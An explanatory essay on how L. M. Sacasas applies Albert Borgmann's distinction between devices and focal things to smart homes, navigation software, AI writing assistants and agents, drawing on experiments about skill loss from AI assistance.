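# L. M. Sacasas's use of Albert Borgmann's device paradigm to judge digital tools and AI assistants

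## Borgmann's distinction between devices and focal things

L. M. Sacasas, an American essayist on technology, argues that a tool can give people just what they want from it and still deprive them of something, because the effort it saves also taught them a skill or brought them together. He takes the core of this argument from the philosopher Albert Borgmann (1937–2023), who held that modern devices supply a result while hiding the work of producing it. In *Michael Sacasas*, a podcast interview from The Examined Life, Sacasas discusses what people should therefore keep doing for themselves, even if a machine can do it for them.

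Sacasas began his blog, The Frailest Thing, in late 2009, during the first semester of a doctorate he never finished. He ended the blog after ten years, as he explains in *The Best of “The Frailest Thing”*, and now writes a newsletter, The Convivial Society. In *what are people for*, Davis introduces him as executive director of the Christian Study Center, and Sacasas tells Davis that his interest in technology began with a book he read as a theology student, about why many Christians live as if they were atheists.

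Borgmann grew up in Freiburg, Germany, and taught philosophy at the University of Montana for five decades from 1970. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* traces his interest in technology to Martin Heidegger, but Verbeek (2002), in *Devices of Engagement*, points out that their methods differ. Heidegger looked for a way of seeing the world that lay behind technology in general, while Borgmann starts from particular objects, such as a stove or a television, and looks at how people live with them. He set out his theory in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). The critic Alan Jacobs, in *The Year of Focal Practices* (2023), summarizes the theory instead of quoting it because he finds the Borgmann of 1984 still too Heideggerian to be lucid. The central idea can be explained with one example, heating a house.

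### The stove and the furnace

According to Borgmann, people took up modern technology in the hope that it would free them from toil and enrich their lives. He calls getting both at once availability. In the chapter *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, Borgmann (1984) says a good is available when it is "instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe, and easy."

Warmth in Montana a hundred years earlier was not instantaneous, ubiquitous, entirely safe or easy. Someone had to fell trees, saw and split the logs, haul and stack the wood, and then build a fire each morning. With central heating, a person turns a dial. Some rooms had no heat, no room was heated evenly, and people went cold in coaches, sleighs and some shops. A central plant heats the whole house. A fire could also burn a child or set the house alight, whereas a furnace keeps its flame shut away from the family. Somebody had to know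 how to lay the fire and then keep an eye on it, which is the job the thermostat now does.

The furnace is better on every count, and Borgmann does not dispute this. He is interested in what else went on around the stove. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood, so each had a task the others relied on. A cold stove marked the start of the day. Sawing and carrying wood kept the family in physical contact with the seasons, and the children learned a skill from their parents. All of this was inseparable from the chores, so the thermostat removes it along with the chores and the smoke.

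Borgmann calls the stove a thing, in a special sense of the word. A thing is inseparable from its surroundings, which he calls its world, and from people's dealings with it, which he calls engagement. Engagement is both bodily and social. People come to know the world through a practised body, and their skill gives them a character and a place among others. Since nobody can master every skill, people also know much of their world indirectly, by using what their neighbours make and watching them work.

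A device, by contrast, supplies one good and relieves its user of everything else. Borgmann calls this good the commodity, or informally "what a device is there for", such as warmth from a heating plant, communication from a telephone, or a meal from a packet of frozen food. The machinery is the part of the device that produces the commodity. It tends to shrink or disappear from view because machinery that people notice usually needs tending. The device paradigm is Borgmann's name for the pattern in which commodities become easier to get while the machinery becomes more hidden.

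Borgmann uses "commodity" to mean a good separated from its origins, not simply something for sale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a farmers' market with a drive-through restaurant. Both sell food, but only the drive-through's hamburger is a commodity in Borgmann's sense. It comes through the window with no sign of where the beef came from or how it was cooked, while produce at the market keeps its ties to a place and to the people who grew it.

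Borgmann distinguishes the comfort that devices provide from the comfort that servants gave the rich. A lord could sit in a warm room without chopping wood, but he still had to deal with servants, who had moods, could disobey and could fall ill. The owner of a furnace has no such relationship to manage. Devices save people from dealing with one another as well as from work, and Borgmann counts that anonymity as part of what is new about them.

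### Why the loss is hard to see

Engineers can completely change a device's machinery without confusing anyone about what the device is. Borgmann's example is a watch, which used to have a spring, a balance wheel and a dial with hands, and now has a battery, a quartz crystal and a row of digits. The two kinds share almost no working parts, yet an owner who swaps one for the other just has a new watch. Similarly, when televisions went from tubes to transistors to silicon chips, viewers experienced a series of better televisions. Borgmann calls these functional equivalents. They are physically different, but users see them as the same device because they identify a device by its commodity.

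Borgmann thinks this habit of identification conceals the loss. If people sort heating equipment only by how well it heats, the wood stove, the coal furnace and the gas furnace form a single line of improvement, and going from stove to coal furnace looks like the same sort of step as going from coal to gas. But switching from coal to gas replaces one hidden machine with another and leaves the household much as before, while removing the stove also removes the children's job and the place where everybody sat. Nobody counts these as losses, because nobody thought of them as what the stove was for. Borgmann concedes that many people at the time would have called the job and the gathering place a nuisance.

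For evidence that the change was of this kind, he turns to George Sturt, the last of a family line of English wheelwrights, who published a memoir of his shop in 1923. Sturt's men chose timber by its natural curve, sometimes years before they had a use for it. They shaped each wagon to the soil and slopes of a particular farm and to the customer's horses, with some dimensions fixed to a sixteenth of an inch. Then timber was felled in the wrong season during the war, machines cut through wood regardless of its grain, and the men earned higher wages for duller work. Sturt wrote that he had not realised at the time that a new world was forming around him. The case is vivid and fits the theory well, but it is one man's recollection. Sturt also owned the business, so his report of warm feeling between employer and employees deserves some caution.

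### Ignorance and work as objections

Borgmann raises two objections to his own account. One is that the machinery may be hidden only from people who never learned how it works, in which case better technical education would make the public at home with its furnaces and computers again. A related idea is that people have become unwilling to maintain what they own. Borgmann cites Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which recommends understanding and caring for machines as a cure.

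Borgmann first answers that much of the ignorance results from the products themselves. Nobody can repair a paper napkin or a disposable pen, and stainless steel needs no polishing. Microcircuits are too small and dense for anyone to mend, and only a few people know in detail how they are made. He argues that a computer's being "friendly" is a measure of the gap between everyone's ability to use it and almost everyone's ignorance about it, and he counts many professional programmers among the ignorant.

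Borgmann then supposes that education did improve. People would understand their devices but could still do little with that understanding by way of care, repair or bodily skill. The understanding would also be anonymous. Someone who knew wagons could look at one and learn something about who had built it and for what kind of country, but nobody can learn this from a circuit board. This seems the stronger half of his reply because it does not depend on how ignorant people are, and a single good repair manual would not refute it. It is weaker against machines that owners can take apart, such as motorcycles.

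The other objection is that people deal with machinery all day at work, so it can hardly be hidden from them. Borgmann replies briefly that the device paradigm has reshaped labour too, so most jobs do not acquaint people with the machinery as a craft would. He later softened this in *The Moral Complexion of Consumption* (2000), where he allows that production, though deeply marked by the paradigm, still requires and rewards skill. His case is then mainly about home and free time, which he thinks people regard as the part of life that is truly their own.

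### Focal things and focal practices

Borgmann calls the things that devices tend to displace "focal things," from the Latin *focus*, meaning hearth. A focal thing is an object that requires skill and attention and gathers people around it. A focal practice is "the decided, regular, and normally communal devotion to a focal thing" (quoted in East, 2024, *The Gift of Reality*). "Decided" means that people commit themselves in advance and keep to it when they are tired or busy, so a family that eats together only when everybody feels like it does not yet have a focal practice.

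Borgmann gave plainer examples in conversation with Wood (2003), in *Prime time*. He paired focal things with focal practices, such as a meal with preparing it, a trout stream with fly fishing, the wilderness with hiking, and a guitar with learning to play it. Someone learning the guitar has to train both hands and ear, and by doing so joins a tradition of music and a community of musicians.

Borgmann's full contrast between the guitar and the stereo comes from a 1995 essay, as the page references in Miller's *On Instruments and Aesthetics* show; the 1984 chapter only lists the stereo among its devices. The owner of a stereo gets music at once, in any room, without practising and without other people. The playing may be far better than anything the owner could manage on a guitar. Borgmann complains that music has become "a disembodied, free-floating something" that listeners consume apart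 from anyone's effort to make it. The machinery has changed from record player to compact disc to streaming service, but the commodity is still music. The philosopher Eric Mullis, whom Miller discusses, updates the example with the iPod, which lets people play recorded music away from a wall socket.

This comparison suggests a rough test, which is whether a person can become more skilled at using the object. Someone who has played the guitar for ten years will sound different from someone who has played for one, but nobody becomes a masterful operator of a CD player. Borgmann writes that a device, as a rule, does not offer enough variety and resistance to distinguish an expert user from a middling one, and that engineers keep making devices more "skill-repellent." He admits mixed cases, though. A sports car can challenge its driver, and an electric guitar, which depends on machinery to be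 heard, can inspire virtuoso playing. The distinction therefore describes a tendency, and an object that needs electricity is not necessarily a device in Borgmann's sense.

Not every old-fashioned thing is a focal thing. Verbeek argues that Borgmann uses "engagement" for both exertion and meaning, and slides from one to the other. People once drew water from a well because they needed water, and a tap meets that need. But people don't go running to get somewhere or hold a feast just to stop being hungry, so no device could do these things for them. If Verbeek is right, a device can replace a chore directly but can only crowd out a focal practice. Borgmann describes this kind of crowding when he tells Wood that two or three hours of television a day must displace something else, such as storytelling, reading, visits to friends or walks around the neighbourhood. The stove is therefore a slightly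 misleading main example, because it was both a source of heat the family needed and a centre for the household, and the furnace took over only the heating.

### Which burdens to keep

Borgmann distinguishes between kinds of technology. A stove, a guitar and a wheelwright's axe are all technology. Sacasas makes the same point when he restates the theory in *Why A Life Made Easier By Technology May Not Necessarily Be Happier*, and adds that Borgmann does not deny that modern technology has improved the quality of life.

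Borgmann welcomes many of the benefits of devices. He told Wood that medical technology and the warmth of furnaces are "wonderful things," even though the furnace is his best-known example of a device. In the 2000 article he writes that people should accept, and even improve, safety, ease, ubiquity and instantaneity in health, transport and utilities. He calls a complete return to a life of engagement neither possible nor desirable. But he thinks these gains oblige people to clear a central space in life for focal things.

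Borgmann objects when technology goes beyond relieving burdens such as hunger and disease and starts to relieve ones that people would do better to keep. His usual example is cooking dinner and getting everyone to the table; another is writing letters. He says that most of the burden in these activities is getting started. Once people cross that threshold of effort, the burden disappears and the reward is high, whereas switching on the television takes no effort and gives little reward.

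That is a claim about how people feel, and researchers could in principle check it. Borgmann conceded in 2000 that there was at best "scattered and indirect evidence" on how people divide their time and money between focal practices and consumption, and he asked for social research on it. He also gives no formula for deciding which burdens are worth keeping. Difficulty alone doesn't make a burden worthwhile, since hauling water was hard and he does not want it back. In the interview with Wood, he advised parents to begin with something they already love, because a focal practice does not last when people keep it up out of guilt.

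## How Sacasas judges what a digital tool displaces

Sacasas developed his way of judging tools on his blog, The Frailest Thing, mostly in 2014, by applying what Borgmann wrote about furnaces and stereos to software. He usually sums up the device paradigm by saying that machines become easier to use and harder to understand. He used that wording in *More on Mechanization, Automation, and Animation*, a post he wrote for the blog around the end of June 2014.

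The line leaves out Borgmann's point that a furnace would give its owner little to do even if the owner understood it. Sacasas covers this in the same post, adding that ease of use reduced physical engagement and rearranged people's social world.

Sacasas comes closer to Borgmann when he proposes the word "practitioner" as an alternative to "user," which hardly fits someone who plays the piano. Unlike a user, who may only have bought a device, a practitioner has learned a skill and could get better at it. Sacasas admits that "practitioner" can make sentences awkward.

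In *Why A Life Made Easier By Technology May Not Necessarily Be Happier* (7 April 2014), Sacasas found a similar contrast in three essays by Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University. Wu distinguishes demanding technologies, which take time to master, keep the user fully occupied and carry a real risk of failure, from technologies of convenience, which need little concentration and give predictable results. Sacasas thinks Borgmann anticipated this distinction by nearly thirty years, and he equates Wu's demanding technologies with focal things.

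Wu's and Borgmann's accounts overlap less than Sacasas suggests. A hard single-player video game meets all of Wu's conditions, but it barely engages the body and doesn't bring people together. Sacasas partly acknowledges this difference when he notes that Wu attributes the appeal of demanding tools to a biological need for challenge, and that Borgmann adds bodily and social engagement.

### The smart home

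In June 2014 Apple announced HomeKit, software for running a house's appliances from a phone. Someone could tell Siri, the phone's voice assistant, that they were going to bed, and the phone would dim the lights, lock the doors and set the thermostat. Sacasas responded on 6 June with *It's Alive, It's Alive* (2014), a post on his blog, The Frailest Thing. He recalled an interview in which Borgmann said that in the perfectly smart home "you don't do anything." Borgmann added that people stop noticing such conveniences after a week, and that they don't sustain anyone.

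Adam Thierer, a technology policy writer who often argued with Sacasas in the blog's comments, replied that this wasn't true. He said homes had been getting smarter for decades, and people had found more to do in them. His power tools had shortened jobs that used to take weeks, and the month before he had used them for fun, to build a storage unit for his vinyl records.

Sacasas conceded that Borgmann had been speaking casually and that it might be better to say people in a smart home do nothing of consequence, or nothing sustaining, though he added that even this could be an overstatement. He also told Thierer that the work in his garage sounded like the engaging work Borgmann champions. This is a significant concession, because if a machine that does one chore gives its owner time for woodworking, automation can make room for a focal practice as well as displace one.

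So a good deal depends on what people do with the time they save. In *An interview/dialogue with Albert Borgmann and N. Katherine Hayles* (1999), Borgmann said he considered most automatic gadgets trivial improvements individually. But he argued that once they handle every chore, a home's inhabitants become "the passive content of their sophisticated container." He expected that most people would not use their freedom inventively and would keep watching television, as they already did in their free time, only with more glamorous material.

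Time-use surveys could test that prediction, but neither man gives figures. Thierer cites his own garage as evidence. On the other side, a reader told Sacasas about living for six months in a house without running water or electricity, where heating a pan of bathwater took up to an hour of work with an axe. He called the bath bliss but said he could manage it only about once a week.

Sacasas also replies that people may never get the time a tool is supposed to save. He refers Thierer to *More Work for Mother*, a book on household technology by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan. Wu, who also draws on Cowan, argues that when each task becomes easier, people expect more of themselves and of others, so a person who once wrote several long letters now writes hundreds of emails. In an essay on convenience for The Frailest Thing in the spring of 2019, Sacasas took a related point from the political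 theorist Thomas Tierney: whenever people overcome one limit on speed, they run into the next, so they can never satisfy the wish to go faster. This reply weakens the case for convenience on its own terms, without appealing to focal things. It doesn't help much with a chore like cleaning toilets, which Thierer would happily give to a robot so that he could take his daughter to the batting cages.

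### Mechanization, automation and animation

Thierer had also argued that the smart home was nothing new, since even a log cabin needed upkeep. Sacasas answered in *Mechanization, Automation, Animation* (The Frailest Thing, 23 June 2014) by dividing the history of home heating into three stages. The furnace mechanized heating by having a machine produce the warmth. The thermostat automated it by removing the need to keep checking the temperature. The Nest thermostat learns its owners' preferences and adjusts itself, a third stage that Sacasas called animation, though he worried that the word might mystify more than it clarified.

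In the follow-up, Sacasas names what people stop contributing at each stage. Mechanization ordinarily displaces physical labour. Automation displaces attention. It also displaces the will, since nobody has to intend each thing the machine does. Animation displaces agency and judgement.

This helps in judging tools that save hardly any effort. Sundar Pichai, then in charge of Google's Android software, had imagined a car that would sense a child getting in and change the music to suit. Sacasas quotes Nicholas Carr, author of *The Glass Cage*, a book about automation, who responded that the joy of parenting might lie in small gestures like picking out a song. Sacasas can say that the parent has given up a small judgement about the child, a loss that a critic who looked only at physical labour would miss because turning a dial takes so little effort.

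Carr, however, doubted the scheme. He commented that automation differs technically from mechanization because it adds sensors and feedback, but he could see no such difference between automation and animation, so the last stage might only be a metaphor. Sacasas replied that he meant a difference in what the machine can do, like that between a car with cruise control and a car that drives itself, though he conceded that the boundaries were fuzzy. A driver using cruise control still has to steer, so his example does show a real change, but it looks like one of degree.

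Sacasas also speculated that people want responsive machines because modern science emptied the natural world of spirits, and they want their surroundings to feel alive again. The philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Borgmann's theory already explained the trend more simply, and asked for evidence. Sacasas accepted that he still had to find some. The three stages don't depend on this speculation.

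Sacasas told Selinger that mechanization and automation fit the device paradigm nicely but that animation seemed to call for an update. He ended the follow-up by asking whether animation needs a new category beyond thing and device, and left the question open. The Nest thermostat seems to fit Borgmann's idea of a device very well, since it supplies warmth through machinery that nobody tends. The best reason for a new category is that a tool that predicts what its owner wants takes over part of the choice of end, whereas Borgmann's device takes over only the means, as with an ordinary furnace, whose owner still decides how warm to be. This hardly matters with a thermostat, because people notice a cold room and can change the setting, but it matters more when software sorts what people read and believe.

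### Four questions about outsourcing

Selinger and the legal scholar Brett Frischmann wrote in *The Guardian* about a case of this kind, Facebook's plan to have algorithms rate the trustworthiness of what its users share. They feared that users would let the algorithms judge for them and lose practice at judging, when democracies need citizens who can think independently. Sacasas built on their article in a post on The Frailest Thing, *Evaluating the Promise of Technological Outsourcing*, which he wrote some time between the smart home posts and April 2019. He credits Selinger with the idea of outsourcing, which means giving a tool work that people would otherwise do themselves.

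The form of his questions comes from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. McLuhan and his son Eric proposed asking four things about any human product: what it enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it brings back from the past, and what it turns into when people push it to its limit. Sacasas concentrates on what it makes obsolete. Most people would think first of older tools, as the car displaced the carriage. Following Borgmann, he counts human effort and skill as well, and he arrives at these questions:

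1. What kind of labour does the tool displace? It may be physical, cognitive, emotional, ethical (the work of conscience) or volitional (the work of the will).
2. What end was the labour for, and did it have other effects that people may not have noticed?
3. Was the labour essential to that end, or to those other effects, or only accidental?
4. Which skills did the labour sustain, and are they valuable in themselves or useful elsewhere?

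Sacasas calls the five kinds of labour too neat and offers them only as an aid to thinking. He considers avoiding all displacement impossible and undesirable. He uses learning to illustrate the unnoticed effects. People who learn a subject through an apprenticeship, from many books or from the web may end up with the same knowledge, but Sacasas thinks each way of learning forms different habits and so a different sort of person.

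Sacasas writes only a couple of sentences about satellite navigation. He says its explicit aim is to get from one point to another, but using it may also change how a person experiences a place, and this may have political implications. All four questions can be applied to this example.

Navigation software mostly displaces cognitive labour, such as reading a map, keeping track of turnings and remembering landmarks. It also displaces some volitional labour, because the driver no longer chooses the route. The end is to arrive. Finding the way also teaches drivers how a town fits together, including the parts they have no reason to visit, though they may not notice this effect. Sacasas doesn't spell out the political implications. One guess is that people who cannot picture a neighbourhood take less interest in what the council does to it.

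The labour of finding a route is accidental to arriving. An ambulance driver should take the fastest route, and it makes no difference to the patient who worked it out. The labour is much closer to essential for getting to know a town, though a resident could also learn the streets by walking them. How much a driver loses by following spoken directions therefore varies. A visitor with one meeting in a strange city loses almost nothing, while someone who has just moved there and follows the directions every day may still not know the city after a year. The new resident could study the map before leaving and turn on the directions only when lost.

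The skills at stake are map reading and a sense of direction, which are also useful on a mountain or when a battery is flat. In *Outsourcing Without Fear*, the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that people who rely on outside supports for a task develop less ability to do it unaided, and he thinks calculators probably have made people much worse at mental arithmetic. Some loss of wayfinding skill is therefore likely, but we can't tell by reasoning alone how large it is or whether it spreads to other kinds of thinking.

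Whether the loss matters also depends on whom one is assessing. Wu imagines a time traveller from 1914 who questions a woman behind a veil and concludes that she is nearly divine, when she is only looking things up on a smartphone. Wu observes that technology enthusiasts judge the person and the phone together, while critics judge the person without the phone. Sacasas's question about skills concerns the person without the phone.

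For the same reason, Sacasas's list is better at finding losses than benefits. With GPS, some people with a poor sense of direction go to places they would never have attempted with a paper map. None of his four questions identifies this benefit, but McLuhan's question about what a tool enhances would. Sacasas says that displacement is not the only effect to consider, so anyone using his list should put McLuhan's question back.

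### Essential to what?

Sacasas's judgment depends mostly on the distinction between essential and accidental labour. His clearest case is someone who pays another person to perform acts of charity on their behalf. The hungry may still get their dinner, but the person who paid has undermined part of what would have made the acts virtuous. The distinction works well here because nobody can be charitable for someone else. Exercise and apologies are similar. Pumping sewage is just as clearly accidental labour, since nobody thinks the work is part of the purpose.

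Cooking dinner is a harder case because its end can reasonably be described in two ways. If the end is to feed the children, the cooking is accidental and a delivery will do. If the end is a household whose members look after one another, the cooking may be essential. The four questions give no way of choosing between these ends, so a person needs a view of the good life before they can reach an answer. Sacasas accepts something like this. He told Thierer that people who know what kind of person they want to be, and what kind of society they want, can then ask whether a technology will help. Elsewhere on The Frailest Thing, he asks whose ethics should guide technology in a society that disagrees about ethics.

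Thierer proposed agreeing on measures, and he listed life expectancy, income and leisure time among those he valued highly. In *Technology and the Inadequacy of Values Talk* (The Frailest Thing, 5 April 2019), Sacasas takes his best argument against relying on such measures from Borgmann. Borgmann says that when technology leaves people disoriented, they tend to ask what their values are. They then treat technology as the means of realizing those values, without questioning the means. For example, a family that decides it values health might buy an app that plans and orders its meals, still taking for granted that a meal is something to procure.

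Borgmann adds that political debate is usually about measurable values, such as employment and productivity, which suits commodities because they are easy to measure too. He thinks the significance of focal things lies in their ordinary physical details, not in some mysterious extra property. There are so many of these details that any list of quantities will leave much of it out. People can convey this significance, he writes, only through "testimony and appeal."

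This complaint also applies to Sacasas's own method. He asks what end a piece of labour served and then whether the labour was essential to that end. This separates means from ends, which Borgmann says we must stop doing when we talk about focal things. Sacasas partly repairs this by asking about unnoticed effects, which lets him count what happened during the work as well as what it produced. Borgmann would presumably reply that no list of effects is ever complete. But The Frailest Thing reports that Borgmann thought people should keep discussing values, as a matter of prudence and teaching, because a deeper analysis of technology is forbidding without that familiar starting point. The four questions can be defended in the same way, as a place to begin. Relying on testimony raises a separate difficulty, because Thierer and the man with the weekly bath both gave it and they disagreed.

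## AI assistants and the loss of skill

Sacasas's case about AI also begins with testimony, this time his own. In the interview for The Examined Life, he explains Borgmann's hearth and furnace, then turns to a debate among writers on Substack, which hosts his newsletter. Some of them suggest giving a language model a thesis and some notes, letting it write the first draft, and then revising the result so that the text still passes through the writer's mind. Sacasas objects that "very often I learn what I think about something through that drafting process." He writes something poor, scraps it and starts again, and he may find that his argument was weaker than he thought or that he has reached a conclusion he didn't expect.

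Borgmann's term "device" fits the language model, though Sacasas doesn't apply it in this passage. A writer who asks for a draft gets text as a commodity, without the work of producing it. If the writer also wanted to find out what they thought, skipping that work defeats part of their purpose.

Sacasas wrote his four questions about outsourcing years before ChatGPT, but they apply quite well to this case. Drafting is mostly cognitive labour, but it is partly volitional because the writer has to keep deciding what to claim. Its end depends on who wants the writing, and Sacasas mentions an editor, a teacher and an employer who might each want a thousand words. The employer only needs good advertising copy, so the drafting is accidental to that end. The teacher assigns an essay on the French Revolution to make the pupil think about it, so the drafting is essential. A newspaper column falls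 in between, since readers need only a good column, but a columnist who never tested the argument may be unable to defend it. Drafting also trains people to notice weak arguments. They need that skill to revise a machine's draft, so the proposed compromise relies on a skill that it gives them less practice in.

Revising can also help writers find out what they think. A writer who reads a fluent draft and feels that it isn't right has learned something, perhaps faster than by staring at an empty page. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), Sacasas discusses Steven Johnson's related advice to ask the model for arguments against one's own view. Sacasas quotes Charley Johnson's reply that an objection the model writes still comes from outside the writer's head, and that people can surrender their judgment to the rebuttal as easily as to the original claim. This is fair, but the same is true of a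 human editor's objections, and few people think that editors stop writers from thinking. The difference may be that an editor usually sees a draft that the writer has already written.

Sacasas had already given a fuller account of what drafting does in *Re-sourcing the Mind* (2024), where he calls it the labour of articulation. He says that searching for the right word changes what a person thinks and feels, rather than just labelling a thought they already have, an idea he connects with the philosopher Charles Taylor. His example, taken from the writer Matthew B. Crawford, is a father who used ChatGPT to write the toast for his daughter's wedding. The guests may have heard a better speech, but the father skipped the work of finding out what he wanted to tell his daughter, and it is hard to see how anyone else could have done that for him.

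The essay opens with an old version of this complaint from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which King Thamus rejects writing because people who rely on it will stop exercising their memory. Defenders of new tools often cite Thamus as an early false alarm. Sacasas answers them with the media critic Neil Postman, who thought Thamus was right that writing would weaken memory but wrong to suppose that it would do nothing else. Sacasas adds that people who remember less have less to draw on when they speak, and so are more tempted to let a machine speak for them. But the history also counts somewhat against Sacasas, because writing made drafting possible, and drafting is the skill he wants to protect. Thamus didn't foresee that skill, and language models may likewise lead to skills that nobody can yet describe.

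### When the machine does it well

In 2024 Sacasas called the output of language models "often soulless," but better models would not weaken his argument. In *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026), he grants for the sake of argument that machines can think, reason and use language as people do, and says this gives people no reason to stop doing so. Aircraft fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, but the kite has no reason to stay on the ground, because it never flew to prove it was unique. In his view, people should likewise think and write because it makes them happy.

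Better models alone do not refute Sacasas. Evidence about people could, for example if those who hand over their writing turned out to be just as happy, or found the same satisfaction in something else. The comparison with a kite also leaves out money, since translators and junior programmers get much of their practice from paid work. Sacasas acknowledges that some people can turn machines against others, but he treats that as a different problem, although the two are hard to separate for anyone who learns mostly on the job.

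Sacasas is more concerned with demoralization. He cites Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, who reported that sadness had become common among professors and students there. Marc Watkins argues that students can come to doubt the point of their skills without using AI at all, because they see it in advertisements and watch classmates do homework with it. Sacasas admits that this evidence is anecdotal. If it holds up, AI could deskill even people who never outsource anything to it, because they no longer see why they should learn.

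In *Render Unto the Machine*, Sacasas asks why people find it believable that machines could replace them. He draws his answer from Ivan Illich, a social critic who argued that modern institutions such as schools and hospitals teach people they cannot manage without professional services. Sacasas thinks this earlier loss of skill prepared the way for AI, which takes over most easily where people already work like machines. He describes spending a couple of hours with a credit card company's customer service, dealing first with an automated system, then with employees who behaved much like one, and finally with a person who took responsibility for his problem. He would happily leave the scripted work to machines.

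That account fits the first AI features in office software better than it fits current AI. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) lists protein structure prediction and helping doctors with diagnosis among AI's uses, and neither is mindless work. Earlier deskilling may explain why people welcome a replacement for dull tasks, but it doesn't explain how much work AI can replace.

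### Agents that act for their users

Late in 2024, people were predicting an age of AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Sacasas responded in *Life Cannot Be Delegated* (2024), which takes its title from a 1964 essay by the historian Lewis Mumford. Mumford thought modern society bribed people with every material comfort, provided they wanted only what the system supplied. Sacasas combines this with Illich's idea of a threshold past which a useful tool begins to defeat its own purpose. He doesn't rule out agents, but urges particular care in delegating tasks through which people look after one another, build skill, make moral judgments or take responsibility.

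Sacasas doesn't work through a particular case, but his idea is easy to apply to agents that send email and buy things for their users. An agent that reorders printer ink takes nothing of value from anybody. But if an agent identifies a friend's upcoming birthday, picks a present and sends a warm note, the user may not have thought about the friend at all. Unlike a furnace, this agent identifies the job as well as doing it, much as in the stage Sacasas once called animation.

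Help with one birthday hardly matters, and it may even make a forgetful user a better friend. Sacasas says that the threshold at which such help becomes harmful varies from person to person, and he leaves finding it to practical wisdom, so people may discover it only after they have crossed it.

Agents also hide their machinery more thoroughly than Borgmann's devices do. A heating engineer understands a furnace even if its owner doesn't, but the engineers who build and train a language model can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer. Borgmann doubted that technical education was a remedy, and here his doubts apply even to the experts. In *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious* (2026), Sacasas worries that as people hand more tasks to agents, more of what happens in the world will escape human judgment. He connects this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's fear,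 expressed in 1958, that people would become able to do things they could no longer think or speak about.

The user of a chatbot, unlike the owner of a furnace, can ask it questions, but Sacasas thinks the conversation makes the problem of hidden machinery worse, because it soothes people and gives them a false sense of clarity. An AI agent can give a plausible reason for choosing one shop over another, but that reason may not be what produced the choice. Still, a user who can ask for the steps and check them elsewhere is better off than one who can't ask at all.

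### What experiments show about skill

Researchers have tested the narrower claim that people lose skill when they use AI assistance. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, another with a tutor version that gave hints and drew on teachers' advice, and a third with only a textbook and notes. During practice, the plain-chat group did 48% better than the textbook group, and the tutor group did 127% better.

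The researchers then gave the students an exam without AI. The plain-chat group did 17% worse than students who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those students, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Students had improved greatly during practice with AI, but those gains were a poor guide to what they could do alone. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

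Something similar happens to adults learning at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, which could write the full solution on request. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The assisted group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the researchers suspect that this is how they learned.

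Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people on fractions, which most adults already have some grasp of. In their larger fraction experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the answers supplied in advance. After 11 problems the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone tried three more alone. The AI group solved 71% of these and the control group 77%. An earlier experiment had found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules may have kept more weak participants in the AI group. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the questions correctly and the control group 89%, and the AI group also skipped more questions.

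These sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. Participants also earned the same whether or not they answered correctly. The results may therefore reflect a lack of practice or patience more than a loss of ability, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

How people use AI seems to matter a good deal. In Liu and colleagues' larger fraction experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Among Shen and Tamkin's developers, the four who delegated all their coding averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. People chose these approaches themselves, so the more determined ones may have chosen to do more of the work, although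 the groups in the fraction experiment had scored similarly beforehand.

The Turkish tutor study is better evidence because the researchers changed the tool instead of comparing students' habits. *AI Cosmos* (2026) also reports that people learned more from a purpose-built learning system than from a plain assistant, by a little over half a standard deviation, but this result doesn't compare either one with unaided study. Ease of access matters too. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, as one would expect from Borgmann's account of availability. Those who asked did worse once help was removed.

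None of this tests the drafting argument directly. Kosmyna and colleagues studied essay writing in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), but Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. Liu and colleagues also describe the evidence from Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors performing colonoscopies as correlational, so it cannot establish that AI caused any loss of skill.

### Directing and reviewing as new skills

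Another possibility is that people are exchanging old skills for new ones. Rousse and Scapini call the new skill orchestration, which means directing AI systems, judging their output and answering for the result. Their main example is Maya, an accountant at a restaurant chain who had three months to build a revenue system in software she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code and nothing worked. She did better once she asked it to teach her the steps, and she caught its errors by comparing the results with her own spreadsheets. Her case makes it harder to classify a language model simply as a device, because Borgmann thought that devices leave little room for expertise and Maya clearly got better at using ChatGPT.

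A second example is less convincing. Scapini's eight-year-old daughter made a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT and the music generator Suno, and a friend asked whether she had learned anything. Rousse and Scapini answer that she learned to guide the tools and to tell when the lyrics missed what she meant. Perhaps she did, but she didn't have to train her hands or her ear, as someone learning the guitar in Borgmann's example would.

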